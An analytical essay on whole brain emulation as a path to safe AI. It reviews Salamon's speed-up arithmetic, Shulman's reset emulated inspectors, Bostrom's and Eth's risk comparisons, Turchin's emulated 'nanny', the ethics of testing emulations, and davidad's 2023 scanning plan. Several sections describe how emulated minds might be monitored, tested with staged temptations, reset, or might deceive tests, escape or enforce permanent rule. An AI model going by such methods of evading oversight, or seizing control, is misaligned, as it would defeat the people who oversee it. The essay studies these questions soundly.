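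The value of p depends on what alignment research involves. If it is mostly mathematics, p might be tiny, and the 4,000 years would be less far-fetched. But much current alignment research consists of training models and testing how they behave. A one-month training run would seem to last 83 years to an emulation running at a speed-up of 1,000. The slow computers that Salamon counts as protection against reckless experiments would delay careful ones just as much, so 5% seems optimistic for this kind of work.

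Bottlenecks make the proposal much less impressive, but they don't refute it. 78 years is still longer than AI has existed as a field, and the team would consist of exceptional people who could all be copied.

### The cost of waiting for trustworthy emulations

The calculation also assumes that the project's first useful emulations will be trustworthy. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) doubted this, because engineers would improve emulations gradually and might make productive ones well before faithful ones. He imagined early emulations as something like brain-damaged amnesiacs whose makers had altered them, often in novel ways, until they worked better. They could be very valuable to an employer without having the stability, loyalties or ethics of the person scanned.

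A careful company or state would keep working until it had something better. Meanwhile a less careful one could put the damaged version to work and gain an enormous advantage. Shulman's point can be added to the formula. Let w be the calendar time a project spends waiting for trustworthy emulations after it could have used productive ones. If L is its lead over the nearest rival that would use productive ones, its usable research time is

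U = S × (L − w)

With S at 19.6 and a lead of four years, a project loses 19.6 years of research for each year it waits. It has about 59 years left if it waits one year and about 20 if it waits three. If it waits four years it has none left, because its rival also has productive emulations by then, and if it waits longer it falls behind.

Extra speed can't make up for this, because S multiplies the remaining lead, which is zero when w = L. Suppose the project expects to wait for three and a half years of its four-year lead. Shortening the wait by six months would double its usable time, while doubling the speed of its emulations from 1,000 to 2,000 would gain it only about 1%. It should therefore spend its money on fidelity rather than speed. Shulman suggested that untrusted emulations working under human supervision could help shorten the wait.

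Schons expects generic emulations before copies of particular people, which suggests that w is large. If the gap is ten years, even a lead as long as the one in nuclear weapons would run out six years before the trusted team could start.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and founder of organisations working on AI risk, raised a further problem at a Carboncopies workshop. According to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), he feared a stage at which emulations are highly capable but not quite human, and wondered whether giving up part of their humanity might give them an advantage. If it did, the careful project wouldn't catch up just by finishing its work, since its faithful emulations might be worse at their jobs than the rival's damaged ones.

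The restriction's ban on rival emulations is in effect an attempt to increase L. If nobody else may run productive emulations, the project's lead over other emulation projects lasts as long as the ban does, so it could wait ten years if the ban held that long. Without a ban, the project has only its existing lead. Salamon and Shulman's platform may well need some enforcement during the wait, though it doesn't need permanent enforcement.

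### Bostrom's doubts

Bostrom returned to emulation in *Superintelligence* (2014). He accepts that it could extend a leader's advantage, and gives a more extreme example than Salamon's. With a six-month lead and a speed-up of 100,000, patient and safety-minded emulations would have 50,000 years to work on controlling AI. If 5% of the work ran at ordinary speed, they would complete only about ten years' worth of work. But Bostrom adds that the project might use its six months to form a singleton, after which it could take as long as it liked.

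Bostrom is nevertheless reluctant to recommend speeding up emulation research, because it may first lead to what he calls *neuromorphic AI*, which borrows from the brain without reproducing anyone's mind. Neuroscientists could learn some of the brain's general methods long before they could copy a whole person, and programmers could use those methods in AI. He considers neuromorphic AI especially dangerous because its makers could imitate parts of the brain without understanding how the whole thing works, and because it wouldn't have human motives by default. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he writes that brain-inspired AI would likely come first, then crude emulations with distorted minds, and only later faithful copies.

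Salamon had noticed this difficulty. Emulation needs better hardware, better brain imaging and better computational neuroscience, and she said that all three would also speed up brain-like AI. Of everything in the proposal, she was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first. At the Carboncopies workshop, Anders Sandberg and the foundation's chairman, Randal Koene, were less worried. Wiley reports that they thought emulation depends mainly on knowing what neurons do at a low level, and that this knowledge might not help AI research much. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is more pessimistic, partly on the grounds that others would probably be able to exploit partial emulations.

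Bostrom's other objection is that emulation adds a dangerous transition. People would probably still develop mature AI after emulations arrived, because it would be more powerful than any emulation, and they would still have to survive its arrival. If AI came first, there might be only one transition.

Let b be the risk of catastrophe if biological humans develop AI without emulations. Let a be the risk from introducing emulations, and b′ the remaining risk from AI once emulations can help. Emulation first is safer only if

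a + (1 − a) × b′ < b

Suppose emulations halve the risk from AI, from 20% to 10%. Developing emulations first is then safer if their arrival carries a risk below about 11%. But the attempt might produce brain-inspired AI instead. If the arrival of emulations carries a risk of only 2%, a successful attempt leaves a total risk of about 12%. If a failed attempt produces brain-inspired AI with a 30% risk, the attempt must have more than a 55% chance of success to improve on the original 20% risk. Nobody knows the real values, but the example shows that a project with a good chance of success could still increase the risk.

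Bostrom thinks b′ is probably lower than b. Fast, numerous emulations would be closer to the AI's level and might control it more easily, though he warns that the gap could still be wide. He is much less confident that a is small. People understand the abilities of ordinary humans, but not how a human mind responds to enhancement. A person selected for exceptional virtue might behave differently when offered the chance to dominate the world. An emulation transition also might not be slow. *Superintelligence 27*, notes from an online reading group on the book, adds that there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation, and the ease of copying suggests that events could move fast.

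Bostrom concludes that promoting emulation makes most sense to someone who is very pessimistic about humans' ability to control AI, but fairly relaxed about brain-inspired AI, a second transition and a world with several competing powers. They would also need to expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, and prefer superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late. Few people are likely to hold all these views.

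### Eth's case for emulation first

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts most of Bostrom's framework but prefers that emulation come first. Eth compares AI built from the ground up, brain-inspired AI and emulation, and draws their expected safety as a J-shaped curve. On this curve, safety first falls as designs become more like a brain, because they get messier and harder to align. It then rises steeply as designs approach a full copy of a person, because they include human values such as compassion.

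Eth thinks a in the inequality is small. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies, and small copying errors might do little harm because brains tolerate minor damage. Eth argues that even a malicious emulation would find it hard to seize power, since none of the seven billion people who already have human-level intelligence has done so.

That last argument is weak because none of those people could think 1,000 times faster than everyone else or make 10,000 copies of themselves overnight. The platform proposal depends on emulations that can do both, so its supporters can't also assume that emulations would be no more dangerous than ordinary people.

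Eth also expects b′ to be much smaller than b. People would probably want to emulate researchers who were cleverer and more ethical than average, and if such a team couldn't build safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to do so. Emulations could also help to teach an AI human values. One proposed method is to let the AI observe people and receive their feedback. Fast emulations could provide far more feedback than biological people in the same time, although the judgements of thousands of copies of a few people wouldn't vary much.

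This part of the case depends on who does the work. Eth admits that if the market chooses the researchers, profitability will probably matter much more than ethics. Hanson's emulated workers might still be patient, law-abiding and unlikely to make mistakes, which would help. But they would live in a more competitive economy than today's, and their employers might treat AI safeguards as a luxury. The restriction would deal with that problem because researchers would still be selected for their character but no longer for their profitability.

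To reduce the risk of ending up with brain-inspired AI, Eth recommends developing nanoscale neural probes, which would record chemical and electrical activity from inside a living brain. Eth thinks these probes are probably necessary for emulation, because so much of the brain's processing happens within cells. They are less necessary for brain-inspired AI, in Eth's view, because its developers can fill gaps with their own inventions. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought that slicing preserved brains and doing laboratory experiments on neurons might be enough, but Eth very much doubts it. Schons describes a research path closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's. The disagreement is unresolved, since nobody has yet emulated even a worm.

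Eth concedes that the probes would also speed up brain-inspired AI relative to AI built from the ground up, but thinks the likely timing still favours developing them. Brain-inspired AI and emulation both depend on neuroscience and would probably arrive close together, while AI built from the ground up could come much earlier or later. Suppose the probes speed up emulation by three years relative to brain-inspired AI, and brain-inspired AI by three years relative to AI built from the ground up. If emulation would have arrived two years after brain-inspired AI, it now arrives first. But if AI built from the ground up would have arrived 20 years before or after brain-inspired AI, three years don't change which of those two comes first.

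Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere on the J-curve between brain-inspired AI, the least safe design, and the emulation of a particular person, the safest. If generic emulations come first, as Schons expects, the earliest products will not use the safest design.

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who also spoke at the Carboncopies workshop, thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and preferred engineered systems. Events since then have mostly favoured engineering. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, concludes that emulations aren't a competitive starting point for superintelligence and aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI.

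In Salamon's arithmetic, L is the leader's advantage over other emulation projects. If Schons's dates are about right, L is probably negative when measured against machine-trained AI, even before any waiting begins. In that case, emulated researchers could serve as a platform for building safe AI only if a moratorium held back machine-trained AI for decades.

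## Emulated inspectors who enforce the restriction

Someone would have to enforce a decades-long moratorium or a ban on rival emulations. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested that emulations could serve as police and treaty inspectors, with their operators resetting them to the same tested state after every short shift. Turchin, in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, proposes that an emulated volunteer watch the whole world for dangerous AI. Resetting would make emulations more reliable guards but poor researchers, and it may seriously wrong them.

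### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a *superorganism* if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He expects such groups to outproduce emulations that want to survive as individuals. Part of the advantage comes from replacing tired workers with rested copies of themselves, as in Alexander's example of the surgeon. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape such a job.

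Education might bring larger gains. A superorganism could teach a skill to a million copies of one person by different methods, keep the copy that learned best and delete the others. The next round would start from that copy. The group could test simulated drugs and brain surgery in the same way, though Shulman expects most of these changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. A group that refused to delete anyone would have to keep paying for hardware to run the copies from every failed experiment.

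Shulman thinks some people alive today hold views that would make them willing members. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. He admits that the question was about a single successor, not about one copy dying so that another can carry on. Someone who regards deletion as death might still accept it for a cause, as a soldier does. Even a person who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make them loyal to one another. If she is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, she will want each copy to care about the other as much as about itself.

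Once wages have fallen to the cost of hardware, superorganisms need only a modest advantage to outbid everyone else for machines. Competition then eliminates the wish to go on living, an example of the competitive erosion that Bostrom described.

### A rival economy that doubles in weeks

A government could forbid superorganisms within its borders, though Shulman suspects it would need emulated police to enforce the law. Other countries that allow superorganisms are a larger problem. Suppose one such country starts with a thousandth of the world's output, and its economy doubles every four weeks while the others barely grow. After ten doublings, or 40 weeks, it would produce as much as the rest of the world combined, so other governments would have less than a year to notice, agree on a response and act.

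Small differences in growth rate matter too at these speeds. Suppose two countries with equal economies use emulations, and careful rules lengthen one economy's doubling time from four weeks to five. After a year, the other economy is six times as large as the careful country's. Shulman expects the careful country either to drop its rules or to fall under its rival's influence, perhaps by force.

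He adds that superorganisms might be more willing to start a war. In his example, a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. People who value their own lives would consider that a disaster, but a superorganism that routinely deletes its members might not, because it could replace them as it built new hardware. If the hardware doubled every four weeks, replacing them would take about 13 weeks.

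All this depends heavily on the growth forecast that Caplan thinks very unlikely. If the first country's economy doubled once a year, the others would have about ten years to respond, long enough for sanctions or a treaty.

### Police and inspectors from a saved file

Shulman thinks superorganisms could also solve the problem. A government would test one emulation with staged temptations, much as Salamon's project would, and study its software directly. If the emulation passed, the government would save that state and copy it as needed. Each copy would work for a short time before a fresh one replaced it, so no copy would have time to change its mind. Shulman imagines up to one such officer for each of the other residents. These officers could enforce the limits on copying and experimenting with emulations that the restriction requires.

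He extends the idea to treaties between governments that don't trust each other, in a world where a different superorganism runs each state. Each side contributes copies to a joint inspection team. The team runs inside a program that protects its members from tampering, and everyone can read the program's code. All members check the incoming video and other data together, and each has a separate way to raise the alarm. Messages to the outside are public and short, which leaves little room for codes. After the visit, the operators reset the whole team.

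A country can admit emulated inspectors to its most secret laboratories because resetting them after the visit erases their memory of it. If the only messages allowed are "violation" and "no violation", the visit reveals a single bit of information. Human inspectors can't be limited in this way, because an engineer who has toured a weapons plant remembers the layout.

Shulman thinks the arrangement could grow into a singleton as more states joined, because the members together could stop any one of them from breaking away. Emulations would have good reason to build it, because it could end competitive erosion, which he fears would push groups into changes that risk insanity. But erosion might already have made the emulations quite inhuman by the time they succeeded, so he recommends choosing and testing the earliest ones with great care.

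When the restriction begins, one project would have emulations and many governments would have none. Those governments would have to either trust inspectors who all came from that project or get their own emulations, which the restriction forbids. Each government could instead nominate a person for the project to scan, and the governments could jointly guard the hardware that runs the resulting emulations. Each government would still need to check that the project had copied its nominee faithfully, and no accepted test for that exists, even for an emulation of a fly.

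### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that coordination is valuable but doubts that shared values are an easy way to get it. He thinks Shulman treats a mind's values as a small file that can be copied into every part of a large system with almost no effort. Real values may be hard to separate from the rest of the mind, and they may change as each part of the system adapts to local conditions. Finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Hanson points out that teams and firms share values much more closely than nations do, and the same pattern holds among animals.

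He also sees a drawback in running only short-lived copies of one central emulation. Copies that specialise become better at their own tasks, but there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. The emulation that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist. And because evolution and culture have long pushed humans towards loyalty to their teams, he suspects that extra loyalty would reduce something else, such as mental agility.

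Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start life with certain resources and end its life when it could no longer pay for hardware. Emulations would need property law anyway to protect themselves from strangers, so applying it among copies of one person would cost little more.

His reply is persuasive about the economy. Workers in one trade might well all be copies of the same highly trained emulation, as he expects, but that is no reason for one superorganism to run every trade. His reply is less persuasive about inspectors. A reader of his post suggested that emulations don't need to agree about everything, as long as each puts the group's needs above its own life. Inspectors could differ in most of their opinions and still be loyal to the treaty. Contracts also work best under a court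 that can enforce them, and joint inspections are meant to make up for the lack of such a court between hostile states.

But Hanson's point about copies of a single mind does apply to inspectors. Suppose a method of hiding banned hardware fools an inspector 30% of the time. Three inspectors who judge independently will all miss it in only 2.7% of cases. Three copies from the same save will tend to make the same mistake, so all three might miss it almost 30% of the time, and adding more copies would hardly help. Smugglers could also keep using a trick that worked once, because a reset inspector can't learn from being fooled. Shulman wanted several lineages in each team because governments distrust one another, and the same mixture would also make inspectors less likely to share the same mistakes.

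### Turchin's emulated nanny

Turchin assumes that nobody can build a safe, self-improving superintelligence, and that only another AI can stop someone from trying. Ben Goertzel had already proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat smarter than humans that would monitor the world and prevent dangerous developments. Turchin thinks a system as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees would be nearly as hard to control as the superintelligence it was meant to prevent. He prefers an emulation, which would have human values and intelligence and couldn't easily improve its own tangled code.

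He estimates that running an emulation 1,000 times faster would raise its performance only by a factor of roughly the logarithm of 1,000, which is between three and ten depending on the base. He considers this a safety advantage. If the estimate is right, the 4,000 years of research from Salamon's platform would shrink to between 12 and 40. This matters less for a guard, since operators can watch more places by running more copies.

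The candidate would study moral philosophy, programming and AI safety for years, and would have to be "copy-positive", or content to exist as many copies that operators often reboot. Doctors would then end the volunteer's biological life and scan the brain. Turchin compares the risk to an early astronaut's and lists the rewards as immortality, a form of global power, and eternal fame or hatred. He doubts that Western society would accept this. He also worries that a seemingly ideal candidate may be a psychopath, and would rather have a council of different minds than a single ruler. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), on whom to emulate first, similarly puts safeguards for humanity ahead of other tasks. Its criteria include some that are much easier to check than virtue, such as a suitable age, no physical injury to the brain and no mental disorder.

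Turchin lists objections to the plan and answers most of them:

| Objection | Turchin's reply |
|---|---|
| Someone may build superintelligence later anyway | The nanny will prevent it |
| People commit crimes, crave power and become depressed | Such behaviour isn't the norm, and simpler AI tools can correct it |
| Small copying errors could distort the person's values | Tests can compensate for this |
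| The goals of a brain-like mind are hidden, even from itself | People can understand their goals and follow rules as laws |
| Emulations might evolve unpredictably | The nanny will prevent this, and engineers will seal its workings |
| Small changes could unbalance the mind | None |
| Brain-like AI may be hard to turn into a nanny | People know more about brains than about any other general AI, since no other exists |
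| Brain modelling is far behind | Developers can build a working model of the mind's functions instead |
| The research will speed up brain-inspired AI | Neural networks have already done most of that |
| The plan enslaves a human being | None |

Two of the replies assume that the nanny already works. The claim that people understand brains better than they understand any other general AI is less convincing than it used to be, because developers can now test machine-trained AI on a huge scale, while nobody has a human emulation to test.

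The simpler AI tools are a more serious problem. They would record the emulation's thoughts, keep its emotions within limits, reward useful work and watch for mental illness. Controlling an emulation's emotions and rewards modifies it, and the volunteer earned their good record without those modifications. A commenter in *Superintelligence 22*, another set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, argues that brains are robust only against problems that animals face, such as ageing and injury. Direct changes to a simulated brain could affect parts that evolution never had reason to protect. Bostrom worried about enhanced minds for similar reasons, and Turchin's plan would put such a mind in charge of policing the world.

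Turchin admits that brain scanning lags "catastrophically" behind other AI. His main substitute is a model built from blocks that each use ordinary machine learning to do the job of a part of the brain. He concedes that if this model were too simple and effective, it would be the kind of general AI that the nanny is supposed to prevent. He thinks a national intelligence agency equipped with narrow AI is a more realistic guard in the near term, though a less moral one. He concludes that emulation might be safer if there is plenty of time. One of his ways to gain time is to have an AI police force hold back other AI, but that force would have to exist before the emulated nanny did.

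### What a reset erases

A reset removes any bitterness or new political opinions that a copy has acquired, along with everything it has learned. Inspectors can usually work without that knowledge, since most visits don't depend on earlier ones. But some violations can't be detected from a single visit. If a country kept moving the same hidden machines ahead of the inspectors, every team would find an empty room. Someone who remembered the earlier visits, or at least had a good public record of them, would have to compare the reports.

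Researchers lose much more. They could leave notes for their successors, but each fresh copy would have to read them. Suppose a copy works for D days between resets, and catching up on one day of past research takes a fraction ρ of a day. If W is the number of days of research already done, a new copy needs ρW days to catch up, so it can contribute something new only while

ρW < D, or W < D/ρ

With a reset every 100 days and ρ at 2%, research stops once the team has done 5,000 days of it, or about 14 years. Resetting once a year raises the limit to 50 years. Better summaries would raise it further by lowering ρ, but some of what a researcher learns, such as a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, is hard to write down. Longer intervals between resets preserve more of this knowledge but give values more time to drift.

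Shulman suggests saving a new state after an emulation has learned what a job requires, and running the short-lived copies from that state. A researcher could spend a year learning a field, and copies of the state saved afterward could work on many small problems without repeating that year. This reduces the conflict between learning and loyalty, but it gives the testers much more work.

Each new save would need its own tests, because earlier results don't cover what changed during a year of learning. The tests would also take as long, in subjective time, as the next working period, which is a day for an inspector but might be a year for a researcher. Each specialist would need separate tests, since Hanson is probably right that nobody could easily merge them. Ten specialists who each saved a new state every year for 50 years would produce 500 states to test.

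Even good tests would let some risk build up. Suppose a year of research has a 2% chance of changing someone's loyalties dangerously, and tests catch nine out of ten such changes. Whenever they catch one, the project returns to the previous save and loses a year's work. The chance of missing a dangerous change is then 0.2% a year. Over the 78 years of research in Salamon's example, the chance of missing at least one is

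1 − 0.998⁷⁸ ≈ 14%

An inspector who always starts from the same save doesn't accumulate risk in this way. The research may also make the tests less effective. Resetting a copy prevents it from remembering a particular test, but an alignment researcher studies how deceptive minds avoid detection, so each later save would know more about that than the one before.

This conflict is a reason to use different emulations for inspection and research. Inspectors could start every shift from the same old, well-tested save, with no memory of earlier shifts, while researchers would keep their memories and work under the inspectors' supervision. The inspectors would still need a new save occasionally, since an inspector whose knowledge stopped in 2060 might not recognise a banned machine from 2080.

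### Permanent rule

The same emulated police could defend a liberal constitution or, as Shulman writes, "create an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A dictator today depends on officers who may take bribes, lose faith or refuse to fire on a crowd. Emulated police who are regularly reset to a saved state would be as loyal after a century as on their first day. If there were one officer for each resident, the opposition would have very little chance to organise. The dictator's death might not end the regime, since a copy of the dictator could take over.

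Emulated police who are loyal to a person would obey that person even if he or she became a tyrant. If they were loyal to a written treaty instead, they might refuse, but they would also enforce the treaty's mistakes. A ban meant to last until someone solves alignment needs a person or body with authority to declare the problem solved, and whoever holds that authority could keep the ban going forever.

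Joint teams offer some protection, because a group trying to seize power would have to win over several lineages at once. This protection lasts only as long as the lineages stay independent. A government that conquered its partners, or secretly replaced their copies with its own, would control a surveillance system that already reached everywhere. Using few inspectors, and letting them examine only places where emulations or advanced AI might run, could limit the damage. Turchin's nanny has no such limit, because he wants it to be able to see terrorists and other criminals too.

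### Confinement, deletion and consent

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that creates an emulation called Emma in 2080. Its engineers combine scans of thousands of volunteers and adjust the result until Emma thinks coherently. They then place her in virtual worlds and trick her into believing she has escaped, to see whether she will try to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, alter her mind and test her again.

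Bradley and Saad argue that the company plausibly wrongs Emma in ten ways. It creates her for its own ends, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, and deceives, brainwashes, watches, exploits and confines her. It also stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They conclude that anyone who tries to align an emulation ethically must avoid or justify all ten wrongs, and perhaps others that no human has experienced, but they don't rule out that someone could.

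A faithful copy of a decent volunteer would avoid some of this, because the volunteer's values formed over an ordinary life and engineers wouldn't need to rebuild them. But trusting an inspector depends on deceiving it with staged temptations and watching it constantly. The sealed program reassures other governments but also imprisons the inspector. If resetting an inspector at the end of a shift destroys a person, a force with 10,000 posts and daily resets destroys 3.65 million people a year.

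Bradley and Saad don't think consent would justify how Emma's makers treat her, which is a problem for anyone who defends the inspectors' treatment by saying they agreed to it. Emma can't agree in advance to the process that forms her ability to agree, and she can't give informed consent while the company deceives her about her situation. Because the treatment is very harmful and mainly benefits others, Bradley and Saad would also demand stronger evidence of consent than for routine medicine, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger. Her mind also keeps changing, so agreement at one time doesn't guarantee agreement later.

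A human volunteer can answer the first objection by consenting before the scan. The second is less serious for a volunteer, who could agree to a programme of tests that includes deception without knowing when it will happen. The last objection is much harder to meet, because a copy might change its mind an hour into its shift and ask to live. The reset would delete that copy and restore one that still agreed, so to an outside observer the volunteer would seem to have consented every day, even over a hundred years.

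Shulman's design could be changed to reveal this by having each inspector send a public message at the end of its shift stating whether it still consents. The message would survive the reset. If 5% of copies refused, the operators would know that the saved state consented less firmly than the volunteer had claimed. They would then have to decide what to do with the copies that refused. Letting them live on with their memories would expose the secrets the reset was meant to protect, unless they stayed in confinement.

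How bad a reset is depends partly on what makes someone the same person. Shulman mentions the view that losing a copy made the night before is no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, describes the related view that deleting copies may be permissible in some contexts if the memories persist. Resetting doesn't meet that condition because it erases all memories formed since the last save. The party comparison seems reasonable for an inspector who loses a single day, but much less convincing for a researcher who loses ten years of work and friendships.

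The operators could archive each copy instead of deleting it. At Turchin's estimate of 10¹⁵ bytes per emulation, 3.65 million copies would fill more than 3.5 billion one-terabyte drives a year, though storing only the changes since the save would take far less space. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups would solve the problem, because backups multiply the number of people created and leave open what finally happens to those people. An archive would also contain everything the inspectors had seen, so governments might insist on destroying it.

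Supporters of the restriction can still argue that a few harsh jobs are better than an unaligned superintelligence or a vast market in abused emulations. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of such arguments, because people have often used them to excuse atrocities against outsiders. They also note that if every company mistreats its emulations for fear that a rival will do worse, that fear helps create the race. The project enforcing the restriction has a better claim to this defence than Emma's makers do, since it aims to stop the race rather than win it. But that claim depends on the ban working, because if rivals escape the inspectors, the project will have mistreated its own emulations without protecting anyone else's.

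Doubt about whether emulations are conscious doesn't remove the problem. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's below 1%. If a daily reset were as bad as a killing, a 1% chance would make 3.65 million resets a year equivalent to 36,500 expected killings. They tentatively suggest a global moratorium on both deep learning and emulation systems beyond the current frontier, until there is an adequate plan for aligning such systems and treating them ethically. This moratorium would also forbid the emulated inspectors.

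## The 2023 plan to upload alignment researchers

In 2023 David Dalrymple, a researcher at Oxford University who writes online as davidad, proposed a costed procedure for emulating people. He thought it might produce human emulations before 2040 if funding were unlimited. Salamon, Shulman and Turchin all discussed what emulated people could do about AI, but none of them had a costed procedure for making one.

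He presented the plan in May 2023 at a two-day meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford. Sandberg chaired the meeting with Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) explains that many people had come to expect powerful AI much sooner, and that some wondered whether a concerted effort could achieve emulation first. The alignment researcher Lisa Thiergart told the meeting that she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five.

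That November, Dalrymple, Sandberg and Thiergart discussed the plan with jacobjacob, a user of the forum LessWrong, in the written dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). To jacobjacob, emulation looked like a third option besides slowing AI down and making alignment researchers more productive, because a project could run the researchers faster. OpenAI had a similar plan to automate alignment research with machine-trained AI, but jacobjacob thought there might be more reason to trust a copy of a human.

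### From a preserved brain to equations

The plan has roughly seven steps:

1. Researchers preserve a brain, and machines cut it into slices.
2. They embed each slice in a gel that swells until the tissue is 11 times as long in every direction. This technique, *expansion microscopy*, makes synapses large enough to study with visible light.
3. They add antibodies that stick to particular proteins and carry fluorescent dyes, which show what kinds of receptor each synapse has, and how many.
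4. A very large number of light-sheet microscopes, which light up one thin plane of tissue at a time, image the slices in parallel.
5. Software traces the neurons and produces a wiring map annotated with the amounts of each protein.
6. Other teams record activity in living human tissue, scan the same tissue, and train an AI model to predict the activity from the scan.
7. That model converts the annotated map of the whole brain into equations that a computer can run.

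Dalrymple wanted to use organoids, tiny clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory, for the sixth step. An organoid can be thin enough for a microscope to record activity throughout it, and researchers can then slice and scan the same organoid. If the model predicts the recorded activity from the scan alone, the method works on that tissue. A weakness raised in the dialogue is that an organoid has no behavior to test. With a worm, researchers could check whether the copy remembered where the original had learned to find food.

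### Two prices for one scan

When jacobjacob asked for a cost estimate, Dalrymple worked one out on the spot. A human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding the tissue 11-fold in each dimension multiplies that volume by 1,331, which leaves about 1.9 cubic metres to image. He then compared the microscopes with a synchrotron, a machine that accelerates electrons to produce intense X-rays for the stations around it, called beamlines.

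| | Light-sheet microscopes | Synchrotron X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging speed per machine | 10,000 cubic micrometres a second | One cubic millimetre a minute |
| Work required | About 6 million microscope-years | About 3,000 beamline-years |
| Machines needed to finish in ten years | 600,000 | 300 |
| Price of each machine | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total | $120 billion | $3 billion |

The totals leave out research, staff and running costs. At one per square metre, the microscopes alone would cover about the same area as Tesla's factory in Nevada.

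The difference in price may be much smaller than it looks. Dalrymple assumed that engineers would make X-ray imaging ten times faster than it was in 2023. Without that improvement, the project would need about 3,600 beamlines, at a cost of $36 billion. The microscopes, however, would probably get cheaper. If the price falls by 20% every time total production doubles, as another participant suggested, the last of 600,000 microscopes would cost about 1.4% as much as the first, and the whole set would cost about $2.4 billion. But companies already make such microscopes, so some of the early savings have already happened. If they had sold 1,000 before the project began, the set would cost around $22 billion.

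Other speakers at the workshop were far more optimistic. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, said a project could scan every synapse within a year for less than $100 million. Logan Collins of Washington University thought a single optimised beamline could image a human brain in about a year. Dalrymple pointed out that Collins had assumed fourfold expansion, which would show details about 75 nanometres across. That might be enough for a rough wiring map, but not for measuring synapses. Collins replied under the dialogue that he had since produced estimates for 11-fold expansion, which would show details 27 nanometres across.

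On the slower schedule, imaging would take ten years after the machines were built, twice as long as Thiergart expected to have. The workshop's own funding was much smaller than any of these figures. Its participants voted to give first prize, a $3,000 grant, to a group that wanted to compare the imaging methods properly.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Dalrymple thought the proteins in neurons' outer membranes were the most likely technical obstacle, with about a 70% chance of blocking the project. Some of these proteins turn chemical signals into electrical ones. Others shape the electrical pulse or release the chemicals that carry it to the next cell. He guessed that at least dozens of kinds differ enough to affect how a brain processes information, so two neurons of the same shape could behave differently.

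The cheaper method, X-ray imaging, might fail because it can't distinguish enough labels. Fluorescent dyes come in many colours, but X-rays from a beamline have a single wavelength, and it is hard to make more than a few labels that look different under them. X-ray imaging would therefore be enough only if researchers could work out the receptors from a neuron's shape and the size of its synapses. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested something similar, that human neurons may come in only a few hundred types, each recognisable by its geometry. Dalrymple doubted this because learning changes the receptors at individual synapses, and he noted that nobody could test the idea without measuring receptors first. If it turned out to be true, researchers could use the slow method on samples from each brain region, learn how shape relates to receptors, and scan the rest with X-rays.

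The problem with the slow method is that there are more kinds of protein than distinguishable dyes. Researchers could repeatedly wash out one set of dyes and add another, but the tissue might fall apart. Or they could join several dyes into one molecule, so that a unique combination of colours identifies each protein. Dalrymple said that chemistry was his weak point and that he didn't know whether this would work.

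He had a more general argument for ignoring most of the other material in a brain. People react quickly, so their neurons must respond even more quickly. Chemicals diffuse too slowly to carry signals that fast across anything wider than a synaptic gap, so the rest of the signalling has to be electrical. Since electrical differences arise across membranes, the processing behind quick reactions happens in membranes and synapses.

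The word "quick" is a problem because, as a LessWrong commenter called Tsvi objected, people mostly care about thoughts that take more than five minutes, and slower processes have time to affect those. Another commenter pointed out that worms adjust their preferred temperature over several hours by making new proteins inside a neuron. At the workshop, the researcher Barry Bentley reported that in worms only about 1% of the neuron pairs whose activity is correlated have a synapse between them. That figure is less damaging than it sounds, since a third neuron can drive both neurons in a pair. But Bentley also said that most of the worm's receptors for signalling chemicals are not across a synapse from the cells that release them, which is harder to explain if neurons signal only through synapses.

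Another participant in the dialogue thought the greatest danger was that a team might spend years improving the fit of a model that left out something essential, without any clear sign of what was missing. Brain tissue is so complicated that a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any recording. Dalrymple expected AI to speed up the project's computer vision and modelling first. Deciding what the model had left out would be much harder to automate.

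### Copying without understanding

The day after the dialogue appeared, Steven Byrnes (2023) argued in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that researchers would have to understand the brain before they could copy it. Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, wanted to build the same wiring map as Dalrymple but disagreed with him about how to use it.

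In one of his examples, neurons in a nursing mother's brain all release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin at the same time, every few minutes. This behaviour is easy to describe, but it took decades of research to build a model in which the pulses arise from the properties of the individual cells. The cells turned out to coordinate partly by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The work took this long even though the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce and these neurons are unusually easy to reach.

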